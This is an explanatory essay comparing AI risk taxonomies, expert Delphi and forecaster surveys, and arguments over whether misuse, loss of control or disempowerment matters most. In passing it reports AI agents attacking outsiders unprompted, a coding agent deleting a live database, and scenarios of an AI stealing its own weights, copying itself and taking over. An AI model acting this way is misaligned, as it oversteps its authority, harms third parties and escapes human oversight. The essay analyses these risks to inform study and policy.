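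A novice who uses AI to cause biological harm is easy to classify. The same person intends the harm and carries it out, so the case fits the misuse category in each scheme. This is one reason biological misuse appears on nearly every list of AI risks.

In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, state hackers intended the harm, but software did most of the work. Classifying the risk by intent places responsibility on the hackers, while classifying it by labour places responsibility mostly on the software. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberwarfare under "AI race" because rivalry pushes states to automate it, so the same attack with the same model could fall under different headings depending on whether a criminal or a soldier ran it.

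Whether an agent's unrequested attack counts as misalignment or a mistake depends largely on what the agent knew. An agent is misaligned if it recognises that an outsider is off limits and attacks anyway, but it may have made a mistake if a faulty set-up misled it about where it was. The incidents of 2026 included both kinds. Shah and colleagues would presumably also call the Mythos 5 case misalignment, since Anthropic traced it to the model's own reasoning. The configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents would count as an organisational failure in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues.

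The case also shows that "intentional" is ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional if a person or AI system expects it to result from pursuing a goal. Under this definition, an AI agent that expects to damage a company and goes ahead does so intentionally, even though no human wanted it to.

Leaders who seize power are the hardest to classify. Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, so a general who breaks the supplier's rules and uses its model in a coup is misusing it. But if the head of an AI company trains a model for a coup, the case falls outside all four groups. It isn't misuse, because the user isn't defying the developer, or misalignment, because the AI is obeying. It isn't a mistake, because the harm is intended, or a structural risk, because stopping one person would have prevented it. The paper says that its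 groups overlap and leave things out, but this gap shows the limits of a scheme that a developer designed around its own defences, since a company's safeguards are least likely to work against the person who runs it.

Grey and Segerie put power concentration under systemic risks, which they define as threats that no single actor intended. That fits a market that drifts towards monopoly. But a coup is deliberate, so by their definitions it fits better under misuse, which can include intentional acts by nation states and corporations.

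The harm in the last case is not entirely unintended. Each employer intends to replace its workers, and many will have a fair idea of what happens to a country when every employer does the same. They will go ahead because holding back alone would only lose them business.

### Harm that people foresee and don't want

AI safety researcher Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most of the danger is neither accident nor misuse. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. As Krueger writes, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Calling it misuse implies that the people responsible wanted to destroy the world, which almost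 nobody does.

Krueger pointed out that the law has more than two grades of blame. It commonly separates harm that people intend from harm they knowingly risk and harm they carelessly overlook. The old division between accidents and misuse leaves out the last two. The structural perspective that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019 covers only some of these cases, because one negligent company might cause a disaster that a more careful company would have avoided.

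Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's later paper, replied that "accident" often does carry blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" sounded like an excuse instead, because it suggests that no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

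Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also thought an accident could be someone's fault, as when a driver shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop. He wanted to keep a narrower distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does something they never wanted. Without it, he said, newcomers tend to assume that any talk of an AI catastrophe is about a villain, however often someone tells them otherwise.

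Both replies are convincing about the word, but they don't answer Krueger's main complaint. Krueger later explained that the problem was treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed and gave a good counterexample. Two countries go to war, each with an AI system that follows its generals' orders to win, and together the systems kill everyone. The systems did as they were told, so this isn't an accident in Byrnes's sense, but Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call it misuse either. Krueger answered that even the narrower distinction looks doubtful here, because neither side's designers intended human extinction.

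Rob Bensinger raised the case of a would-be dictator who builds a powerful AI and loses control of it. He would count this as an accident, since it doesn't matter what someone wanted from an AI if they can't get it to do that. This seems right as a description of how the disaster unfolds, but it overlooks that the police could have prevented the disaster by arresting the dictator before the AI escaped control, which is a remedy for misuse.

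The vocabulary still hasn't settled. Shah et al. (2025) include a group for structural risks and avoid the word "accident", but Google DeepMind (2025) used "accidents" in place of "mistakes" when announcing the paper.

### One chain through four headings

The categories also overlap because one kind of failure can lead to another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies race to develop AI, one company saves money on information security, and its model leaks to someone who wants to do harm. Shah and colleagues point out that even if a model has good safeguards, someone with the weights can often remove them with a little further training.

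The thief might then give the stolen model an ambitious, open-ended goal and very little supervision, because an agent works better with fewer restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe those as ideal conditions for an AI that seeks power. If the agent then copied itself to other computers and nobody could stop it, the events would have passed through all four of their categories, from AI race to organisational risk, malicious use and rogue AI.

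An investigator who recorded only the last step would call this loss of control and recommend better alignment research. That might well have helped, but so might other measures, such as a binding security standard for every company in the race, a limit on how many employees could copy the weights, or a rule requiring cloud providers to shut down unsafe agents on their machines. Each would have interrupted the sequence of events at a different point, and several would have been easier than solving alignment.

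A misaligned AI could also recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, in an example from Shah and colleagues. From outside, this might look the same as a theft that the person started with the AI's help. For such mixed cases, Shah and colleagues advise using the defences against both misuse and misalignment, and studying whether the combination needs anything extra.

Adding up the probabilities of each category can count chains like these twice. Suppose an analyst gives misuse a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control a 4% chance, and one percentage point of each comes from the stolen-model case. The total is then 6%, not 7%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this problem by keeping its descriptions of how disasters might unfold separate from any estimate of their probability. It also treats misalignment and misuse as two quantities that can each be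 high or low in the same scenario, so the stolen-model case doesn't have to be assigned to just one of them.

### What the divisions are still good for

The categories can still be useful, and several of the people who drew them up say that they overlap. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and offers them as a way to analyse how different harms come about.

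The categories are most useful for choosing defences. One commenter on Krueger's post compared AI to guns. Better safety rules on film sets prevent deaths from real guns mistaken for props; laws and security help to prevent school shootings; and diplomacy helps to prevent wars. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, which is true, but the commenter's point was about remedies. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop an agent from breaking out of a test. A company that files both risks under "AI safety" could easily pay for a defence against one and believe it had dealt with the other.

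Categories also help people find gaps. For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at MIT and CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of risks. Overlap between categories matters less for this purpose. If a hundred laws cover cyberattacks and two cover power concentration, moving a few borderline cases won't close the gap, provided that the coders apply the same rules throughout. Shared definitions are similarly useful in surveys, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used MIT's definitions to tell its 272 experts what each risk meant.

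Keeping the categories separate can also reveal when a remedy for one risk makes another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An obedient model would help a malicious user for the same reason it would help someone planning a coup. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. In the meantime, they recommend good governance, models that are harder to trick, and controls that limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. A developer that reported a single safety score could make its models more obedient and see the score rise without noticing that the models had also become more useful to terrorists.

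## How do experts and forecasters rank the categories?

Specialists in AI risk rank misuse slightly above power concentration and misalignment over the next five years, but the gaps are too small to settle the order. Skilled forecasters think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than the specialists do. In opinion polls, many people say they worry about false information and lost jobs.

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. They asked 272 people from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from MIT's taxonomy. Nearly all participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Almost half were at universities, and nine worked for frontier AI companies.

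### Three rounds and five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see one another's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to judge an argument without deferring to whoever made it, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that come only from misreading them. The experts gave their first estimates in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the panel had answered, read one another's reasons and could revise their estimates. Fifty-eight experts did not finish all three rounds.

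For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
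| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm at the level of the most severe one. A risk that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

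Experts made each estimate for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks.

### A near tie at the top

The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for competition between developers and for the risks closest to misuse, loss of control and power concentration.

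| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The order of these risks is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for competitive dynamics from 12.0% to 21.6%. The intervals for weapons and cyberattacks and for power centralisation are wider, and all four include 19%. These intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts are all wrong in the same direction.

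Axios' article on the study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), lists five risks that "stood out with higher probabilities". It leaves out misalignment, at about 17%, but includes false information in fifth place, at 12.8%. The five listed are actually the risks with the highest *mean severity*, rather than the highest probability.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines mean severity as the probability-weighted average of harm scores, which run from 1 for negligible harm and 2 for minor harm up to 5 for a catastrophe. This treats the steps between levels of harm as equal. An expert who is certain that a risk will do substantial harm, perhaps killing 50 people, gives it a mean severity of 3. So does an expert who sees an even chance of no harm and of a million deaths. The measure also barely separates the top five risks, which all scored between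 3.44 and 3.49.

Mitigation changes the order slightly. Misalignment falls by about 8 points and power centralisation by 7, which widens the gap between them from roughly one point to two. Competitive dynamics falls the most. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), which get much less attention in debates about catastrophe, end up level with the highest-ranked risks.

One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits. The experts' estimates only weakly support this. They thought mitigation would remove about 39% of the danger from power centralisation, compared with 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and some of that difference could be due to rounding. Environmental harm looks more persistent. PPC Land, a trade news site, puts it at 17% under business as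 usual, so mitigation would remove only about 30%.

It is also unclear which measures the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a specific budget or policy would skew the answers. One expert imagined limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another counted on governments slowing AI progress, which many people wouldn't call pragmatic. A third, writing about power centralisation, assumed that "Pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases would take too long to matter. If many others assumed the same, risk estimates for power centralisation stayed high because nobody in the scenario was trying to reduce it.

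### A catastrophe that kills nobody

The study's highest figures include purely financial losses and the collapse of democratic institutions, so Axios misread them when it described them as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

Experts' written comments show how much the $100 billion threshold mattered. In a comment on cyberattacks, one expert spread the sum over five years, to get a threshold of $20 billion a year, and argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more. The same threshold led to the same conclusion in a comment on financial scams. On this view, the catastrophe has already started, and the open question is whether anyone will stop it. Another expert thought the scale was badly flawed because losses could reach $100 billion even in a future that turned out well for most people, for example if a million software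 engineers who earned $100,000 each lost a year's work.

The question also asked about total harm over five years and not, as California's law does, about a single incident.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial run with six experts, because some AI risks already did more than $10 billion of damage each year. Severe losses still stop at $10 billion, so an expert who expected $50 billion of damage had no correct answer.

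The scale probably favours risks with large, predictable costs over unlikely risks that could kill enormous numbers of people, because it counts an epidemic that kills 50 million people and $100 billion in fraud losses as one catastrophe each. A government that cares about expected harm needs to know how far each risk could exceed the threshold, which these probabilities don't measure.

Disempowerment also fits the scale awkwardly. An authoritarian takeover counts only as severe, the same level as a $200 million loss. If a group used AI to seize one country, that would count as a catastrophe only if its rule became permanent or democracy collapsed worldwide. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in, which belongs to the top level, may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the figure for power centralisation includes some outcomes far worse than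 most of those counted in the figure for cyberattacks.

### What the headings cover

The study can't show whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger, because its highest-rated risk includes both. "Dangerous capabilities" covers any harm that comes from an AI system being good at things like deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether a criminal directs the system, the system has its own aims, or something goes wrong. The 21.5% includes the opinions of one expert who justified a high rating by pointing to drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which soldiers use on purpose, and another who wrote about capabilities that nobody could predict or control.

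"Weapons and cyberattacks" is more clearly about misuse, but it combines biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The evidence for biological misuse is very different from the evidence for cyber misuse, and a combined average doesn't show which one worried people. There are some hints that it was cyber. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the category ranked so high because AI is good at writing code and most infrastructure runs on software. By comparison, even the higher of the 2025 biology panel's two estimates for a human-caused epidemic, 1.5% a year, comes to only about 7% over five years.

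The "Power centralisation" category covers outcomes ranging from dictatorship to ordinary inequality. Much of the experts' commentary is about business. One noted that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Another worried that big companies would drive promising start-ups out of the market. Few people would call these business concerns human disempowerment, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

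The closest heading to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its probability with mitigations lies between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and this was not one of the five that exceeded 10%. One expert who had gradual disempowerment in mind gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. But the heading's definition covers people handing over key decisions, feeling disempowered or losing mental abilities, and another expert took the heading to include suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. An economy that no longer needs its workers would fit better under "inequality and unemployment".

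The five-year limit also lowers the rankings of slow risks. One expert suspected that the worst effects of losing human agency would come after 2030, but still chose it as a top concern because the best chances to prevent it might come before then. There can be a strong case for acting now even if a catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely.

"Competitive dynamics" overlaps with the other categories. Slattery told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so the same disaster can count under both competition and another category.

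For this reason, nobody should add the probabilities together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warn against it. The study found 18 risks that each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would add up to more than 180%.

### Who rated which risk

Experts estimated probabilities only for the risks they said they knew about. For example, 125 said they knew about misalignment, 84 about weapons and cyberattacks, 80 about power centralisation and 34 about environmental harm. This kept people from guessing about subjects they had never studied, but it also meant that a different group estimated each risk. People often choose a field because it worries them, so the four-point gap between cyberattacks and misalignment could reflect differences between the groups as well as between the risks.

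The specialists also disagreed with one another, most of all about how likely the worst outcomes were. Some of those who rated misalignment doubted that AI has goals at all. One expert responded with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while working through a list of tasks it wrote for itself. This expert was willing to call that pursuing a goal, regardless of what was happening inside the system. When experts haven't agreed on what a risk is, their average rating may not describe anyone's view.

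A few very high estimates can also pull up the mean. If nine experts put a risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the mean is 14% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues reported means for the probability of catastrophe, whereas forecasting studies usually report medians.

The timing matters particularly for loss of control, because the panel finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One expert commented that they doubted AI tools were yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Some panelists might now rate misalignment higher, but the study can't show by how much.

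### Three votes each

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same period. This avoids the problem of having different groups of experts judge different risks. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). PPC Land reports 18% for misalignment, but this figure is less certain because the site misidentifies the top-ranked risk.

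No risk came close to a majority. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the most-picked risk received only about twice that.

The vote results overlap with the probability estimates at the top but not further down. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote and twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may vote for risks that are prominent in the news but outside their own expertise, or that they may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The wording probably contributed too, since people voted on their concern over "harm" rather than catastrophe.

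Votes also depend on how finely the list is divided. Three headings cover false or manipulative information, so people worried about that subject could split their votes among them or use all three votes on it. Biological weapons and cyberattacks share one heading, which gets votes from people worried about either. If the two had been listed separately, power centralisation might have won.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

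The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years.

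| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups considered AI more dangerous than engineered pathogens, but this doesn't mean they ranked loss of control above biological misuse. "AI" included every way that AI might kill people, and a virus designed with AI's help could arguably count under either heading. How far AI ranks above pathogens also depends heavily on whether the question is about very large disasters or human extinction. Superforecasters considered a catastrophe from AI less than three times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen, but extinction from AI 38 times as likely.

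The 3% figure for extinction is the experts' estimate, although Saeri and colleagues attribute it to the forecasters. The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that.

Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030, compared with the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions, since the tournaments' threshold of 800 million deaths is far higher than the panel's threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's judgements are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to "within an order of magnitude", but that standard is loose enough to treat estimates of 2% and 20% as consistent.

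Experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions, so definitions can't explain why their answers on AI differed by a factor of five or more. One likely reason is that superforecasters start from how often something has happened before, and AI has never caused a disaster on this scale. Experts rely more on arguments about how future systems will differ from present ones. They may also have entered the field because they found those arguments convincing.

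A good record in other subjects doesn't show that the superforecasters are right about AI risk. In the same tournament, they gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more badly. This weakens low estimates of risk that assume slow progress, but not those that assume people will keep capable systems under control.

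The institute later tried to find out what would settle the disagreement. In *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Neither group changed its views much, even after long discussions. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

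The two groups were far closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics evidently doubt that disaster will come soon or suddenly more than they doubt that it could come at all. Their position leaves considerable room for the kind of slow decline that defenders of gradual disempowerment describe, although the question wasn't about power.

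### AI researchers and the public

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who build AI systems rather than specialists in AI risk. In 2023, they asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Two scenarios tied at 73%: dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Worsening inequality came fifth (71%), ahead of an AI system with badly chosen goals.

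Those researchers didn't dismiss loss of control, however. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely people's *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so the true probability can't be higher than for the first. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The same effect could distort any survey that describes one category more vividly than another.

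Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 66% of American adults and 70% of AI experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, while 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that someone could use it to stir up political chaos.

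Personal exposure explains part of the difference over jobs. An AI expert is less likely than a clerk to expect AI to make life harder, and more likely to have seen it create work. But experts also differ widely among themselves. Pew surveyed people whose work or research involves AI, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. The panel estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even with mitigations. On this subject, risk specialists may be closer to the public than to other AI experts.

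Respondents to polls like these answer about each worry separately, so they can be very concerned about all of them. Participants in the Delphi vote had to choose, and two of their top five choices were still about manipulation and the loss of a shared reality. Experts and the public therefore disagree less about what might do harm than the headlines about catastrophe suggest. They differ more about mass death, where specialists have little more experience to draw on than most people, who have none.

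## Should misuse, loss of control or disempowerment come first?

An official who needs to show that a safeguard works has the most reason to put misuse first, while someone who mainly wants to avoid an irreversible disaster has more reason to start with loss of control. Hardly anyone works on disempowerment, so an extra researcher might achieve more there, if the work can achieve anything. Surveys don't settle the order, because the leading risks score almost the same.

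### How people measure priority

Most rankings start with expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Some also consider whether people could recover. If two disasters each kill a million people, the one that also leaves a dictatorship in place that nobody can remove is worse. Timing matters too, because a danger that could arrive next year leaves little time to prepare. But a distant danger may need early work if the remedy takes decades, as rebuilding a country's institutions might.

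*Tractability* is how far a given effort would reduce a risk, and *neglect* is how little effort the risk gets now. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, combines them with scale to rank the world's problems. In an older post about its method, it measured tractability as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they devote to it. It gave examples of 10 to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where progress is slow.

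Neglect matters because doubling a small field takes few people. Suppose that 1,000 people work on one risk and 50 on another, and that doubling either group would reduce its risk by 10%. Fifty newcomers would then reduce the risk in the small field by 10%, but the risk in the large field by only about 0.5%. The risk with 1,000 people would need 20 times the expected harm for the newcomers to do as much good there.

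A ranking of this kind is meant to help the next person who joins choose what to work on. It isn't a plan for dividing the work among everyone, because each person who joins a field makes it less neglected. 80,000 Hours says that if everyone followed its advice, its list would have to be totally different.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. The table compares two risks over the same period, an attack using an engineered virus and an AI takeover that kills everyone. A government could spend a fixed sum on reducing either risk.

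| | Virus attack | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 80 million |
| Share of the risk that the money removes | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 100,000 | 80,000 |

Expected deaths from the takeover are 400 times those from the attack. But the government would save more lives, on average, by spending the money on preventing the attack, because it can halve that risk and can barely affect the risk of a takeover.

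A small change in one estimate would reverse this result. If the money removed 0.2% of the takeover risk instead of 0.1%, it would prevent 160,000 expected deaths and the takeover would come first again. Nobody can tell which of these reductions a research programme will achieve.

The probabilities are just as uncertain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such calculations can't guide policy. Insurers can price car policies from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have no record of similar events and no precise model. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the 1% in the table were 0.01%, the same money would save 800 people from the takeover instead of 80,000.

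The criticism is right about the numbers, but a government that refuses to estimate them still has to decide how to spend its budget. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. This works well for cheap measures that several camps support, but it gives less guidance when two good measures compete for the same staff.

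The calculation also depends on values. The table counts only people alive today, and anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will put extinction much further ahead. 80,000 Hours counts them, but thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top even if it didn't, as long as AI that transforms society could arrive by 2030.

### A loss with no death count

Gradual disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and then its expected deaths would be zero no matter how likely it was. To rank it against the other risks, someone has to decide how bad it is for a person to lose all say in the future, compared with dying.

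Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of everyone permanently losing their influence. If that loss is 1% as bad as death, the expected harm is equivalent to 8 million deaths. If it is half as bad, the expected harm is equivalent to 400 million. The expected harm from the hypothetical takeover was 80 million deaths, so disempowerment could rank far below or far above it depending only on how bad we judge the loss of influence to be.

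Better evidence wouldn't settle how much weight to give the loss of power. People may disagree about whether a comfortable life under rulers nobody can remove is tolerable or a catastrophe. They also have to decide whether to count the children who would inherit the arrangement. Ranking risks by deaths avoids these questions by giving the loss of power a weight of zero, which is also a judgement, and few people would defend it if asked directly.

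### Harm that officials can demonstrate

The American government has come closest to putting misuse first. In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the country's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" in the description of the centre's work, but the sentence on risks gives the same three examples and still doesn't mention losing control of a superintelligence.

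There is a good argument for putting demonstrable risks first. Officials can test for them, see whether a safeguard has worked and replace it if it hasn't, without having to predict correctly what AI will be like in ten years. Governments also already have institutions that know the subject. By May 2026 the centre's taskforce on testing AI for national security included more than 10 agencies. And cyberattacks that use AI are already harming people, whereas no AI takeover has happened.

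The British mandate is broader. In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Three of its six areas are mainly about misuse: cyberattacks, dual-use science and crime. The others are autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience, which covers the effects of widespread AI on the economy and society. Some of this work could bear on gradual disempowerment, though the institute doesn't use the term.

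The American test is weak because it measures the state of the evidence rather than the size of the danger. Before July 2026, it would have given officials little reason to study AI agents that attack outsiders without instructions. Several companies have since reported such attacks, so the early stages of loss of control now pass the test. A permanent loss of control could never pass in time to be useful, because the disaster would already have happened by the time it was demonstrated.

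Narayanan and Kapoor object to the category for a different reason. They accept that terrorists may find AI useful for making biological weapons, but they don't think this makes bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than the information online makes it an internet risk. Restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment would work whether or not the attacker used AI. That is a good reason to fund those restrictions, but it would justify ignoring AI's contribution only if the restrictions were already strong enough to stop the extra attackers whom AI might help.

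### A disaster nobody could undo

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In November he gave three lectures in Toronto, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. He means that the systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

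Christiano has also given figures for a shorter period. He put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). In an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. If both figures cover the same year and only such a system could take over, Christiano must think that it would do so about 30% of the time.

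The argument for putting loss of control first is mainly that it would be irreversible. People can recover from most mistakes while they are still in charge. After a pandemic they can develop vaccines and tighten laboratory rules, and after a bad law they can elect someone to repeal it. A takeover would end their ability to correct anything, including their earlier mistakes about misuse or inequality. When Christiano joined the board, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

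This argument doesn't depend on Christiano's probabilities being right. Suppose that his estimate of about 50% is a hundred times too high and that a takeover would kill one person in ten. The expected death toll would still be about 4 million, 20 times that of the hypothetical virus attack.

A low enough probability does change the answer, however. The sceptics Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% by 2100, while Christiano's figure for the next three years is more than 400 times that. Tractability is also a problem. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

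His more practical proposal is that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while the Americans were still developing it, and it would then be too risky for the companies to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

OpenAI's leaders have taken a similar position on what matters most. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve,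 and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

Altman and Brockman don't rank the risks, but a company that would give up its most valuable product to avoid one outcome has in effect ranked that outcome first. It is unclear how much this binds OpenAI. They don't say in the post where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

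In addition, OpenAI's suggested yardstick, *perplexity*, measures how well a model predicts text rather than control. The company calls this the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. Two models with the same score could behave very differently when nobody is watching. OpenAI partly allows for this by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

### What would remain if AI obeyed

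In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists risks that show why some people worry about disempowerment even if nobody misuses AI and no system rebels. He imagines that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in a data centre, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

The adviser would first want to know whether the country was hostile, a danger Amodei calls autonomy risk. If it followed instructions, terrorists might use it for destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. If it threatened nobody and only traded with the rest of the world, it could still put huge numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands. The last group is indirect effects, the surprises that could follow from very fast progress.

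Amodei gives disempowerment no heading of its own but discusses it in three places. AI systems could disempower humanity, governments could disempower their citizens by force, and a few rich people could control policy because everyone else had lost their economic leverage. The last possibility resembles Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and Amodei worries that it is already happening. He put the richest person's fortune at roughly $700 billion, while John D. Rockefeller's was about 2% of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today.

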